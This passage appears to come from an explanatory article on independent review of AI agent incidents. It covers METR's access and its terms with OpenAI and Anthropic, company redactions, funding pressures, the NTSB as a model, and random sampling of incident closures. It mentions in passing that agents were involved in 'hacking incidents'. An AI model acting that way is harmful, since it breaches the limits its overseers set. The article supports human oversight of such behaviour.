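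METR and Redwood came closer to testing the repairs in their separate pilot review, but had not verified OpenAI's patches when they reported in October. The public therefore had only OpenAI's statement that the repairs were complete, with no outside evidence that they had been verified.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks. Both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not cover who controls what METR may publish.

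METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by mid-November 2026. It published two other reports on Anthropic in the meantime, which are easy to mistake for those findings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

| METR review | Access | Length | Result |
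|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July, with Redwood | Transcripts, but not the main model | Six days | Published 26 August |
| One section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Not given; "relatively lightweight" | Published 20 October |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and staff interviews | About 11 weeks | Published 5 November |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Wide access to transcripts and staff | Eight weeks, with possible extension | Apparently unpublished |

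The two completed reports on Anthropic suggest how much control a company can keep over a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expected the terms to be different in future.

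Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it would be a weaker reason to hide whether a repair had passed its tests.

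METR has some financial independence from the companies because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the companies give it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. In August METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, so it hardly needs the free tokens. But it does need access, which a company that disliked one review could refuse for the next.

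The NTSB doesn't face that problem, since it can issue subpoenas. It lets manufacturers help gather facts but keeps them out of the analysis, and it decides the status of its own recommendations. METR has no such power, and neither company has said it needs METR's agreement before closing an incident.

An outside reviewer could usefully check a random sample of closures instead of approving every one. Suppose a developer closed 1,000 minor incidents in a year and let a reviewer choose 60 at random to examine in full. If all 60 closures were sound, the reviewer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 1,000 were unsound. The reviewer would need reliable records to do this. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards.
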